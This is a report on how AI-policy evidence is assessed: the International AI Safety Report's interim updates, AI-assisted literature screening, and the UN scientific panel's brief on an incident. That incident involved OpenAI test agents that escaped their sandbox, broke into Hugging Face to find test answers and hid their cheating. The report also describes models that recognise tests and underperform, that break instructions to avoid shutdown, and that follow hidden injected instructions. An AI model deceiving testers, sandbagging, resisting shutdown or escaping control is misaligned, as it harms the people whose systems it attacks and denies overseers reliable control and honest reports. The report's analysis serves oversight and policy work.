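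### Invented citations, shared blind spots and floods of papers

A language model can cite a paper that does not exist. If each reference in a 300-item list had a 1 per cent chance of being invented, the list would contain three invented references on average and have a 95 per cent chance of containing at least one. The UN panel calls for systems that connect every generated claim to reliable evidence. Buck and colleagues suggest that AI agents keep a detailed log of their work that authors could verify and outside reviewers could read.

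Software can quickly confirm that a cited paper exists, but checking that the paper supports the sentence that cites it takes longer. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.2 mentions literature with "only shallow contextual relevance", which an existence check would not catch. For a short brief, someone should read the relevant passage in every source behind a main finding.

Mistakes that screeners share are harder to notice. If two screeners each miss 10 per cent of relevant studies and their mistakes are independent, together they will miss only 1 per cent. Two runs of the same model will probably make many of the same mistakes, so together they could still miss close to 10 per cent. Using models from several developers helps less than it might, because they learn from much of the same text. The UN panel warns that consolidated training data can make systems reflect dominant languages and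 perspectives. Different models may therefore all rank a study in a less widely used language too low.

Pairing a person with a model, as HEDCO does for low-scoring references, gives better protection. The UN panel adds that putting a human reviewer at every step, or at the end, does not automatically improve the result. It would assign people to tasks that are uncertain, ethically difficult or heavily dependent on context, and to tasks that cannot yet be verified automatically.

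Checking a sample of rejected papers is a sensible safeguard, but a small sample can miss many relevant ones. If a team checks 300 of 10,000 rejected papers and finds none relevant, up to about 1 per cent, or 100 papers, could still be relevant. It takes less work to add some studies already known to be relevant to the pile and test whether the model finds them.

Machine-written papers could cancel some of the time AI saves. At otto-SR's specificity of 97.9 per cent, screening 146,276 citations would let through about 3,100 irrelevant ones. If the literature doubled without adding new evidence, that number would double too. Many near-identical papers could also make a weak finding look well replicated. This is similar to what the UN panel calls "synthetic consensus", AI-generated content that simulates broad agreement.

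Buck and colleagues discuss confining search agents to known databases of peer-reviewed work, but point out that this would make it harder to include Indigenous knowledge and reports published outside journals. Even more would be lost in reviews of AI, because much of the evidence on new models is in preprints and company documents. Reviewers could instead group papers by their underlying data and count each data set only once.

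### When a developer's model helps to assess that developer

An expert panel that uses Claude to summarise the evidence about Claude has a conflict of interest, even if nobody at Anthropic interferes. Training may have slightly biased the model in favour of Anthropic or the company's preferred methods, and readers could not rule this out. Anthropic's servers would also process the panel's unpublished drafts.

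Companies also influence the evidence at an earlier stage. The UN panel notes that they largely design the methods for evaluating their own models' safety, and it recommends standardised assessment by independent third parties. TASTE, for example, has two authors who work at Anthropic and a third who was in an Anthropic fellowship programme. An Anthropic model wrote the proposals, and an Anthropic model came top. The preferences came from ten researchers recruited through outside organisations, which is a real safeguard, and several other Anthropic models scored no better than chance. Even so, a panel would be wise to look for a replication from outside Anthropic before citing the result.

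Buck and colleagues list an agreement with an AI company as an option. Such an agreement would be fairly ordinary for a climate panel, but a panel on AI would be using a supplier that its own report covers. The panel would also depend on continued access to the company's models. When Anthropic suspended Fable 5 for everyone in June 2026, any review built on that model alone would have stopped for more than two weeks.

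A panel can reduce these risks by stating which model did which task, running important steps on models from at least two developers, and having people write every passage that compares companies. It can also run open-weight models on its own computers. The UN panel points out that these models keep sensitive data local and that the producer cannot revoke access. They trail the best closed models by some months, but that matters little for screening, where GPT-4.1 already missed far fewer studies than people did.

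## Regular reports with interim updates

A team may read the literature quickly, but its readers still have to wait until it publishes. The International AI Safety Report began as a yearly assessment of the whole field. Less than nine months after its first full edition, the report added short updates between editions.

### From Bletchley to the Key Updates

The UK government commissioned the International AI Safety Report after the Bletchley summit in November 2023, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, from the report's Office of the Chair. An interim version came out in May 2024, the month of the next summit, in Seoul. The encyclopaedia entry *International AI Safety Report* dates the first full edition to 29 January 2025, credits it to 96 experts and says it was meant to inform a summit in Paris. The second edition came out on 3 February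 2026, about two weeks before a summit in Delhi.

Summits therefore set the timetable, and there was no summit in the year between Paris and Delhi. The writers filled part of that gap with two Key Updates. The first, on capabilities and what they mean for risks, came out on 15 October 2025, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025). The second, on safeguards and risk management, came out on 25 November, according to the department's *Second key update* (2025).

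Bengio argued in the foreword to the first update, *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), that significant changes can happen within months, "sometimes weeks". Bengio and colleagues gave examples in an opinion piece published the same day as the update. The leading score on FrontierMath, a set of problems that take mathematicians hours or days, had risen from about 10 to about 25 per cent since January. In one study of software vulnerabilities, the best models' success rate at writing a working exploit in one attempt had risen from below 10 to almost 30 per cent.

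Bengio and colleagues also argue that people quickly get used to new abilities, which makes it hard to keep an accurate sense of how fast capabilities are growing. In January 2025, reasoning models were new and their importance was uncertain. By October, millions of people were using them every day without thinking about it. A series of dated reports can help, as long as each one measures the same thing.

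### Who writes the report and who controls it

As chair, Bengio has ultimate responsibility for the report. Two lead writers (Stephen Clare and Carina Prunkl), three chapter leads and 28 other writers produced the February 2026 edition under him. They work mostly at universities, think tanks and research institutes. A secretariat of 14 people supports them, nine at AISI in the UK and five at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal that Bengio founded. The writers' independence from the secretariat matters partly because AISI also produces some of the evidence on what frontier models can do, and so has an interest in how the writers present it.

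Besides the nominated Expert Advisory Panel and 24 senior advisers, Bengio and colleagues thank 71 individuals, 30 civil society groups and 18 companies for reviewing the report. The companies include Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Reviewing lets developers correct mistakes about their own models, but it also lets them comment on unwelcome findings before publication.

None of these reviewers can insist on a change, because the chair and the writers jointly have full discretion over the content and take up comments "where appropriate". Panel members give technical feedback only. The report makes no policy recommendations, which gives governments less to object to. This arrangement saves the time that line-by-line negotiation would take.

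It also means that a government's support for the report does not imply agreement with its contents. Bengio and colleagues described the first update as having the "backing of 30 countries", but according to its disclaimer, the update does not represent the views of any of the governments that supported its development. A minister can cite it as evidence weighed by independent experts, but not as a text the minister's government has agreed to.

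### How a Key Update differs from a full edition

The February edition runs to 220 pages, according to Transformer's interview with its chair, *Yoshua Bengio*. The first Key Update has about 20 pages before its references, so an official could read it in an hour. The table below is based on the credits and contents of the three documents.

| | First Key Update | Second Key Update | 2026 edition |
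|---|---|---|---|
| Published | 15 October 2025 | 25 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 |
| Scope | Capabilities, and their effect on biological, cyber, labour-market, companionship and oversight risks | Technical safeguards; risk management by companies and governments | Capabilities now and by 2030, eight kinds of risk, and risk management |
| Writers, besides the chair | 18 | 13 | 33 |
| Outside individuals thanked for comments | 5 | 3 | 71 |
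| Civil society groups and companies thanked as reviewers | None | None | 48 |

More people may have reviewed the updates than are credited in them. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources lists the same four Australian organisations as contributors to both the first and second updates, though they aren't named in either document. They may have contributed to the series as a whole. Outsiders can't tell how many people checked an update before it came out.

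The updates were probably no quicker to produce than the yearly report. The latest dated scores in the first update are from August 2025, so the lag before publication was between six and eleven weeks. The second update to the *International AI Safety Report*, published in November (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), includes a chart with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had released about eight weeks earlier, at the end of September. The team finalised the January 2025 edition of the yearly report in late 2024, which suggests a similar lag of one to three months.

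The updates shortened the reporting interval. The two full editions came out 370 days apart, and the October update came out on day 259. On a random day in that period, the newest text on capabilities was 107 days old on average, counting from publication. Without the update, the average would have been 185 days. Publishing the update halfway through would have reduced it to 93 days, the lowest possible with one update.

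The timing probably has to do with who wrote the updates. Every writer credited in either update also worked on the 2026 edition, as a writer or an adviser. Both updates came out while the team was drafting that edition, so they look partly like advance chapters of it. This is efficient, because the team has to do the reading anyway, but it means that updates come out towards the end of the interval between editions. After the January edition, readers got nothing new for more than eight months, then both updates and the 2026 edition in less than four months.

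### Models that recognise tests

The problem of models behaving differently when they recognise a test shows well what an update can add.

This was mostly a theoretical worry when the first edition came out. Bengio told Transformer in February 2026 that several concerns had been "only theoretical until this year". By then researchers had seen early signs of deception, cheating and situational awareness, which is a model's grasp of its circumstances.

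In the October update, Bengio and colleagues reported a few studies in which models recognized that they were being tested and misled the testers, for example by underperforming. They cautioned that most of the evidence came from laboratory experiments, and that other research had found models were not yet good enough at this to cause harm in real use. Reading a model's written reasoning might help catch this behavior, but that reasoning does not always match what the model is doing.

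The February edition has fewer qualifications. Bengio and colleagues wrote that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations. They concluded that reliable safety tests before release had become harder to conduct and that dangerous capabilities could go undetected. In October they had treated the same behaviour as a challenge for monitoring and oversight, with uncertain consequences outside the laboratory.

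The February edition came slightly too late for some readers. California's SB 53 had taken effect in January 2026, and the risk summaries it requires large developers to publish rely heavily on tests of this kind. An official preparing to read those summaries could have learned from the October update that a reassuring result might be misleading, but the warning was so cautious that the official could reasonably have treated it as something to watch. METR found in November 2026 that recent models increasingly distinguish one kind of test from another, which suggests that February's less cautious version was closer to the truth.

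### Agents: two hours or half an hour

The account of AI agents also changed between the documents, but in a way that could easily confuse a reader.

In October, Bengio and colleagues wrote that agents a year earlier could complete only small tasks in limited demonstrations. They reported that the length of software task the best systems could complete half the time had since grown from 18 minutes to over two hours. In their opinion piece of the same day, they wrote that it had grown from about 40 minutes in January to over two hours in August. These accounts can both be right because they start from different months. If "over two hours" means METR's August figure for GPT-5, both imply a doubling about every four months.

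The February edition, though, reports that agents can "reliably" complete some tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from under 10 minutes a year before. When the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report announced that edition, it instead described tasks that would take a programmer "multiple hours". Someone who read the October update and then only February's list of key developments might conclude that the tasks agents could complete had become four times shorter.

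"Reliably" probably refers to a success rate above 50 per cent, which gives a shorter time horizon. The writers changed the measure between two instalments of the same series without saying so in the summary. A line in each document giving both figures would have prevented the confusion.

The October update gave readers much more timely information about agents than the January edition, which the team had finished before most of this growth took place. METR's GPT-5 result was already public, but the update added context that an official who followed only METR's website would mostly have missed. Bengio and colleagues set the two-hour figure beside studies in which the best agents completed only 30 per cent of 175 tasks in a simulated software company, fewer than 40 per cent of realistic customer-service tasks, and 12 per cent of open-ended web tasks such as planning a trip. They also cited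 a small trial in which experienced developers took 19 per cent longer when they used AI tools.

The update had little to add on some subjects. Bengio and colleagues reported that many workers had started using AI, but that headline figures for jobs and wages had hardly changed. Readers would have lost little by waiting until February for this information.

### What the updates leave out

Published criticism of the Key Updates is hard to find. Their main weaknesses are visible in the documents themselves.

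The writers choose each Key Update's subjects and say they focus on areas with especially significant change or substantial new evidence. This is sensible, but they have published no schedule and no rule for what counts as significant. If a Key Update doesn't mention a subject, the reader can't tell whether the evidence hasn't changed or the writers had no room for it. Cochrane's e-cigarette team has published both a schedule and a rule, so its readers can infer from the lack of an update that nothing important has changed.

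The series has dropped some subjects. The January 2025 edition covered bias, environmental effects, privacy and copyright. Neither update treated these as separate topics, and the 2026 edition narrowed its focus to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio and colleagues say they narrowed it after extensive consultation, partly to complement the UN's scientific panel, which covers broader concerns.

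The updates also rely heavily on what companies publish about themselves. Bengio and colleagues put an asterisk on any reference published by an AI company and on any preprint with at least half its authors working at one. In the first update, about a quarter of the 168 numbered references have an asterisk. In the passage on biological risk, nine of the 16 do. This reliance is hard to avoid, because the most important news in that passage was that three companies could not rule out, or had found early warning signs of, a dangerous level of knowledge in their own models, and nobody else had the test results. The asterisks at least let readers see which sources have this problem, and Bengio and colleagues also wrote that many of the biological studies lacked peer review or independent replication.

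The same passage shows that even an update can be slow. Anthropic released the first of those models, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025. Readers of the update learned about it five months later, and readers of the full edition more than eight months later.

Short documents have less room for caveats. One of the most prominent figures in the first update is the leading score on Humanity's Last Exam, which had reached about 26 per cent. The first item in its reference list is an analysis by the research organisation FutureHouse, which concluded that about 30 per cent of the exam's chemistry and biology answers are probably wrong, but the text mentions only that evaluation methods have "known shortcomings". The exam covers many other subjects, so the flaw doesn't undo the rise in the score, but anyone who quotes the 26 per cent to a minister ought to know about it.

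Small mistakes also get through. In the November update, the caption of the chart with Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives the models' release dates as April 2024 to July 2025, but the chart includes GPT-5, which came out in August. The mistake doesn't affect the finding that attackers who hide instructions in the text a model reads still succeed about half the time if they get ten attempts. The success rates are the developers' own figures.

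Bengio and colleagues addressed the worry about quality in advance, writing that the first update would keep the report's "high standards" and expert input. The input was narrower, since they thanked five outside commenters by name instead of 71. That seems enough for a document that collects published results and points out where they conflict, but too narrow for one that had to settle a disputed question, such as how much current models help someone who wants to build a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues left that question open in October.

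### The missing American signature

Bengio confirmed at the launch of the 2026 edition that the US government had commented on earlier drafts but declined to sign the final version. The US Department of Commerce, which had appeared in the 2025 edition, did not respond to a journalist's question about the change.

The lists of countries fit this account. Both Key Updates describe a panel with representatives of 30 countries. The abstract of *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, 2026) gives the number as 29, and the full document's list of countries does not include the United States.

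Nobody has established the reason. The government may have disliked the content, or it may have been avoiding international agreements in general, since it had left the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization that January. According to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026), the White House adviser Michael Kratsios said on 20 February, the last day of the Delhi summit, that the United States "totally" rejects global governance of AI. His statement makes the second explanation more plausible but does not settle the question, because he was not talking about the report, which does not recommend policy or govern AI.

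The decision did not delay publication, because the writers don't need any government's approval. The report also lost little American expertise. Researchers from Stanford, MIT, Harvard, Berkeley and Carnegie Mellon helped write the edition, and the leading American developers reviewed it. But the report lost standing in the United States, where its standing matters most because most of the leading developers are American. An official in Washington citing it can no longer say that the US government supports it. Bengio said the greatest possible consensus was desirable, but he did not think the report depended on American support.

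### Since February 2026

No further Key Update seems to have followed the second edition. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources still counted two Key Updates when it revised its pages in June 2026. After AI agents broke into Hugging Face that summer, the UN panel that Bengio co-chairs published the expert assessment in September, as Hindustan Times' *UN panel raises questions about the way AI models are currently trained* describes.

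Bengio and colleagues' argument for updates is at least as strong in 2026 as it was in 2025. By early December, the February edition was ten months old. At METR's doubling time of 4.3 months, the length of software task that agents can complete would have grown fivefold since publication, not counting any production lag. Officials who want more recent information on capabilities have to combine AISI's posts, METR's measurements and the UN panel's texts themselves.

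The wait may last until the next summit in the series, which takes place in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, according to Swissinfo's *Swiss minister calls for 'genuinely multi-stakeholder' process in AI governance* (2026). If the team times a third edition for that summit, as it did for Paris and Delhi, it will come about 16 months after the second, and the same doubling time would make tasks about 13 times as long. A Key Update halfway through, in October 2026, would have kept growth between publications below fourfold.

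## Briefs written in response to an event

The Key Updates came out when their material was ready. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI can also publish a thematic brief, a short assessment of one emerging issue or event, whenever it thinks one is necessary, in addition to its annual report. The first brief appeared in September 2026, 67 days after Hugging Face disclosed that an AI agent had broken into its systems.

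### How the UN set up the panel

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI by consensus on 26 August 2025, in resolution 79/325. An earlier UN expert group had proposed the panel in 2024. The panel's *FAQ* explains that the resolution calls for a yearly scientific assessment of AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. The panel presents this assessment to governments at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. It may also form working groups, consult outside experts informally and report to the General Assembly up to twice a year. Its mandate excludes military uses of AI.

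An open call in the autumn of 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries. The Secretary-General, António Guterres, nominated 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. The 19 women and 21 men come from all five UN regions, with no more than two of any nationality. They serve in a personal capacity and must disclose any potential conflict of interest. At their first meeting, on 3 March, they elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs.

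Governments choose the panel's members but do not approve what they write. A secretariat led by the UN's technology office supports the panel without directing its scientific work, and the UN cannot review or approve the findings. The members need only broad agreement among themselves, and no member has to endorse every point.

This removes what could have been the slowest step in publishing a brief, but it also means a government can ignore a finding it never accepted. Tony Oweke, who used to negotiate on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists lose credibility if politicians influence them. He says that bodies that fail to balance the two lose their authority.

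Much of the brief's speed came from having the experts already in place. More than five months passed between the resolution creating the panel and the appointments, but the panel published its first report only 120 days after its first meeting. If the UN had waited for the Hugging Face incident before creating the panel, and had taken the same 309 days from resolution to report, the first text would have come out in late May 2027.

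### The preliminary report

Guterres told the members at their first meeting that they were in "a race against time", according to the United Nations' *Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*. They had a few months to agree on working methods, set priorities and deliver an assessment. They published the assessment on 1 July 2026, within five months of their appointment, and called it preliminary because they intended to keep revising it.

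The report is nearly 60 pages long and covers seven areas, from AI science to child safety. Its references include an Epoch AI page dated 28 May, 34 days before publication, a shorter lag than the first Key Update had.

The two series do not always match, though. The panel put the leading score on FrontierMath in January 2025 at 19 per cent, while Bengio and colleagues had put it at about 10 per cent in their opinion piece on the first Key Update. The figures may refer to different sets of problems or test conditions. An official who read both would have had to work out alone why they differed, even though Bengio chairs one group and co-chairs the other.

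The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI warned that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions, and that evidence of violations was accumulating. Its example of AI systems breaking safety instructions to avoid being shut down came from laboratories. OpenAI's agents began breaking into Hugging Face ten days after the panel's report came out. They had already reached the open internet in May, while the panel was still working, but nobody outside OpenAI seems to have known.

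The report's claim to be purely scientific has drawn criticism. McNeil (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It*, points out that the panel worries about a few firms holding too much power while promoting a rapid spread of AI that depends on those firms' investment. McNeil argues that how a state should attract private money or build computing capacity is a political question, regardless of the panel's mandate. The objection is fair for the passages on those subjects, but it applies less to the panel's findings about what AI systems can do, which go out of date fastest.

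### From the break-in to the brief

Between May and July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks got out of their test environment, broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers, and tried to hide that they had cheated.

The public learned about this in stages. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. Five days later, OpenAI confirmed that the agents were its own, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*. The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control* dates the break-in to 11–13 July and says OpenAI staff found the first clues in their logs on the weekend of 18–19 July. OpenAI published its fullest account on 26 August, as Metz and Stone describe in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack*. METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, published their own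 investigation the same day.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Days from Hugging Face's disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | OpenAI's agents have reached the open internet, and an internal team notices | −51 |
| 11–13 July | The agents break into Hugging Face | −5 to −3 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion | 0 |
| 21 July | OpenAI confirms that its models were responsible | 5 |
| 26 August | OpenAI's full account; METR and Redwood's investigation | 41 |
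| 21 September | The UN panel's brief | 67 |

OpenAI took 36 days after confirming the incident to provide a full account, and it may have had no legal duty to report the incident. The panel published 26 days after that account became available. Writing faster could therefore have saved the panel less than four weeks, unless it had been willing to publish on much thinner evidence.

An earlier brief would have made the serious mistake of reporting that control was lost for a few days, when it was lost for about seven weeks. Press reports in July dated the agents' first escape attempts to 9 July, but in August OpenAI revealed that the agents had reached the internet by 26 May and that its own staff had seen it happen.

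Politicians did not wait for either account. In the week of OpenAI's confirmation, two members of the US Congress introduced a bill requiring developers to be able to slow, suspend or shut down their most powerful models, according to Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*. Two months is fast for a panel of 40 scientists but slow for a legislature reacting to the news, so officials who needed an expert view in July had to get it elsewhere. For everyone else, the brief came about eight months before the annual report due in May 2027.

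### What the panel concluded and what it left open

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* draws on both companies' disclosures, METR's investigation and wider research on AI agents. The panel defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system.

Its main argument depends on a distinction between two kinds of failure, which Common Dreams' *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'* quotes at length. An AI system may give a wrong answer because it lacks knowledge or misunderstands the request, and developers can often fix that by making the system more competent. A capable system may also consistently pursue a goal its user does not want, which researchers call misalignment. Making that system more competent doesn't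 help and can make things worse, because it gets better at reaching the wrong goal. The panel puts the OpenAI incident in the second category because nobody had told the agents to cheat on the test or conceal the evidence.

In the panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio said that researchers had long named three conditions for losing control of AI: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. He said all three had now occurred together outside a laboratory. The panel also found that several safeguards had failed at once, including network isolation and agent monitoring.

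The panel, with good reason, did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when one might happen. If incidents like this happen independently and at a steady rate, seeing one in a given summer gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 0.025 to 5.6 for the average number per summer, which is anything from one every 40 summers to more than five each summer. The real rate is unlikely to be steady, because the agents keep improving.

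The panel also took care not to present this uncertainty as reassuring. It wrote that stopping the agents in July does not show that people will keep control of more capable ones.

It also gave governments options instead of recommendations, because its mandate is to be relevant to policy without prescribing it. The options come from fields such as aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity, which manage dangerous systems through incident reporting, independent scrutiny and several layers of safeguards. The panel pointed out that no single company or country sees enough incidents to notice every pattern. This is a strong argument for sharing incident reports internationally, though the panel left that conclusion to governments.

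The restriction probably made the brief easier to agree on. The members, who include scientists from the United States, China, Russia and Iran, can more easily agree on what OpenAI's agents did than on what governments should do about it. In practice, it is hard to separate describing what happened from recommending a response. Qinghua Lu, a member from Australia, said in the same press release, "We need to adapt existing safeguards and develop new ones."

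### An "advance unedited version"

The panel published the brief as an "advance unedited version", the UN's term for a text released before UN editors have corrected it and usually before translation. The term doesn't mean that the scientists are still debating the findings, though they can revise them. The panel released the brief early so that world leaders could have it while in New York for the General Assembly's high-level week, according to Xinhua's *Traditional safeguards for AI agents are unraveling* (2026).

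The haste led to two small errors that an editor would have caught, though neither affects a finding. Lu's quotation in the press release includes the same long sentence twice, and Common Dreams and the Hindustan Times both copied the repetition. The panel's web page also gives the brief two slightly different titles.

The panel promised to post updated versions at the same address and to list the earlier ones, so that readers can tell which text they are citing. The 21 September version was still current at the end of that month, and no later version or second brief seems to have appeared by early December, so the unedited text has been the panel's latest assessment of the incident for nearly 11 weeks. There is probably something to update, since the EU's AI Office was still asking OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents there had been.

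### How the public and governments responded

Journalists reported the brief widely but sometimes left out its qualifications. The panel had suggested that countries may increasingly need to treat AI safety as a shared security problem, not only as something for companies to manage. The Hindustan Times turned this into a statement that AI safety "must no longer be treated merely" as a corporate matter. UN News, the UN's own news service, headlined its story *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026), though the brief contains no recommendations.

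The panel was partly responsible, because its press release said that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and both Xinhua and Common Dreams used the verb "unravel" in their headlines. A reader who saw only the headline would have missed that the panel did not predict severe loss of control.

Yet on the same day, several of its members asked people to speak more calmly. A reporter had asked about Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic employee who had said that the people building AI think it could wipe out humanity by about 2030. The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* reports that Joëlle Barral, a panel member and Google DeepMind executive, replied that "investing in fear is not that helpful". Ressa thought the debate was turning into ideology. Bengio wanted people to separate what scientists know from what they can plausibly extrapolate,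 and added that anyone who shouts can expect someone else to shout back.

Barral's employer builds frontier models and benefits from a calmer discussion, so that advice would not be very persuasive from Barral alone. It is more persuasive from Bengio, who has warned about loss of control for years.

Two days later, on 23 September, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic appeared before the UN Security Council. Both accepted that no state or company could manage the risks alone, according to El Cronista's *AI experts demand independent inspections and emergency shutdown mechanisms*. The session had been scheduled before the brief came out, but the brief gave every delegation an account of the incident by someone other than OpenAI. The brief had no visible effect on the US government's position. In a speech to the General Assembly that week, President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for regulating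 AI.

In July, Guterres had praised the panel's preliminary report as "independent science, drawn from every region, and available to every government". WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that in November, at an AI safety summit the UN held with Barbados, he called for independent oversight and for countries to share lessons from serious incidents. Both ideas are close to the options in the brief, but they predate it.

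### What one incident can show

An incident gives policymakers facts against which they can check their own rules. OpenAI's staff saw agents reach the internet in May, and the break-in followed in July. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" for the company and the world. An official who reads this can ask whether a developer in their own country would have to tell anyone, and how soon. A report that a model might one day escape a test gives the official little to act on.

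Readers may mistake one case for a trend, especially when the circumstances were unusual. OpenAI had switched off the models' normal safeguards and told them to look for advanced ways to attack. Bloomberg reported, according to The Decoder, that one of the three models involved had not gone through the standard training. Johannes Klingebiel, a media researcher, told Straight Arrow that talk of AI "going rogue" helps the company by shifting blame from a badly run experiment to the model.

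Hendrix (2026) put this objection to Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations in *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance*. Nguyen answered that the incident was real and that no laboratory would want it. He added that many security specialists had also dismissed Anthropic's claims about Mythos as marketing until they checked them.

Both can be right, and the panel allowed for both, calling neglected cybersecurity the "immediate lesson" and misaligned goals the graver concern. The agents attacked things because of OpenAI's instructions, and nothing stopped them because safeguards were missing, but neither fact explains why they hid their cheating. So the incident is fairly good evidence that current training can produce agents that deceive their developers, but much weaker evidence about how often agents would do so in ordinary products with the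 safeguards on.

The number of agents in an incident can also make the evidence seem stronger than it is. *The report into OpenAI’s escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) says that about 1,200 agents used a shared message board and around 700 took part in the attack. Because the agents were exchanging messages, their behaviour is closer to one observation than to 700.

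The evidence is only as complete as OpenAI's records and its willingness to share them. METR and Redwood investigated independently, but Jackson and Ford called the limits of that investigation "terrifying". Hugging Face provides a better check, because it kept its own records and published its first account before it knew OpenAI was involved. Readers can therefore be more confident about the break-in than about what happened inside OpenAI during the seven weeks before it.

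Writing briefs in response to events may also favor some risks over others. The panel covers seven areas, but its only brief so far is about losing control of AI. The incident behind that brief had a victim that noticed the attack, went public and could put a date on it. The slow loss of entry-level jobs, or harm to teenagers' mental health, may never produce an incident with a clear date. *Everyone involved, no one in charge*, written by a former OECD official for IPS Journal, makes a similar complaint about the Security Council session. Bengio was the only speaker from outside industry and government, and the session left out AI's effects on work and inequality.

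The broader preliminary report has been useful where a brief about an incident would not have been. In November, at the COP31 climate conference, an initiative led by the UN, UNESCO and Brazil quoted the report's statement that AI produces fluent text more easily than factual text, according to allAfrica's *New Initiative Targets AI and Reliable Climate Change Information*.

Like the Key Updates, the briefs follow no published rule, so governments can't tell what the panel's silence since September means.

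### The Scientific Advisory Board's briefs

The UN's second source of short scientific briefs is the Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, a separate group that advises him and other senior UN leaders on all the sciences. In March 2026 the board issued a brief on AI deception, at least eight weeks before OpenAI's agents reached the internet.

The panel's brief dealt with a particular case of a type of behaviour that the Board's brief had covered in general. The Board could therefore warn people while they still had time to prepare, but it could not cite a company whose agents had deceived their testers and broken into another firm. The panel could cite one in September, but by then OpenAI had already changed its monitoring and Congress had begun to respond.

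The two groups also differ in standing. The General Assembly appointed the panel's members, and the panel gives its findings to all governments at the same time. The Board works for the Secretary-General. A minister citing a UN text in a negotiation will find the panel's easier to defend, because the minister's government had a vote on who wrote it.

The overlap makes extra work for readers. Between March and September the two groups produced three texts about AI systems misleading people: the Board's brief, a passage in the preliminary report and the thematic brief. A small foreign ministry without technical staff has to find all three and decide which is current. The panel could save it this work by stating in each new brief which earlier UN findings still hold.

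## Keeping fast reports accurate

A panel with three weeks to write a ten-page brief with about 50 sources can't wait for journal referees. It may also have to publish before an editor has finished, as the UN panel did in September. But it has time for several quicker checks, which catch different kinds of mistakes.

The panel certifies evidence by deciding whether a finding is credible, and synthesises evidence by weighing several findings, which may conflict, to reach an overall view. Medicine has established procedures for both, while AI policy has few, so report writers mostly rely on their own judgement.

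Certifying a single finding is usually faster than working out what it means for the whole field. One specialist can often confirm in a day that a test score is genuine, but interpreting the score takes much more reading. A fast report can therefore present one well-checked finding and note that it hasn't yet been weighed against the other evidence.

Most of the criticism of the UN panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in was about synthesis, which more fact-checking would not have fixed. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) accept that the agents broke in, but ask why the panel chose this incident for its first brief and why it treated the break-in mainly as a failure to align AI agents when careless engineering and weak corporate oversight could explain it.

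### Rules on sources

Before it starts reading, the panel should decide what each kind of source can support. The first International AI Safety Report considered peer review, but also whether a source was original, influential, and open about its methods, its limitations and opposing views. A three-week brief could use a simpler rule that every headline number must come from the people who measured it. For a test, the brief should also say who paid the testers, how long they had access to the model and whether they were free to publish bad news. At ten minutes each, one person could check all 50 sources in little more than a working day.

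This rule is good at catching claims that become exaggerated as people repeat them. On 12 October 2025, Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 Pro had "solved" one of the Erdős problems, a well-known collection of mathematical puzzles, by discovering that someone had solved it 20 years earlier. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke then wrote that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open". Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, restated this as GPT-5 having found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, called Weil's post "a dramatic misrepresentation", as Fortune (2025) reports. GPT-5 had found existing solutions in the literature, and anyone who traced the story back to Bubeck's post would have found a more modest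 claim.

Strict rules can also exclude the only available evidence. Developers hold most of the test results on biological misuse, so a panel that refused company sources would have little to say about that risk. A better solution is to mark those sources, as Bengio and colleagues do with an asterisk.

### Confidence labels

A confidence label tells the reader how far to trust a finding, but studies of catastrophic AI risk often have none. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) note that these studies typically leave uncertainty implicit in a narrative or a set of scenarios, which makes risks hard to compare. One method they review sorts risks into bands and documents the assumptions behind each estimate.

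Medicine's GRADE scale has four levels of certainty: high, moderate, low and very low. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. Reviewers then lower the rating by one or two levels for each serious problem. These problems include bias, imprecision, indirect evidence, conflicting results and signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. Reviewers can also raise the rating, for example when an effect is very large.

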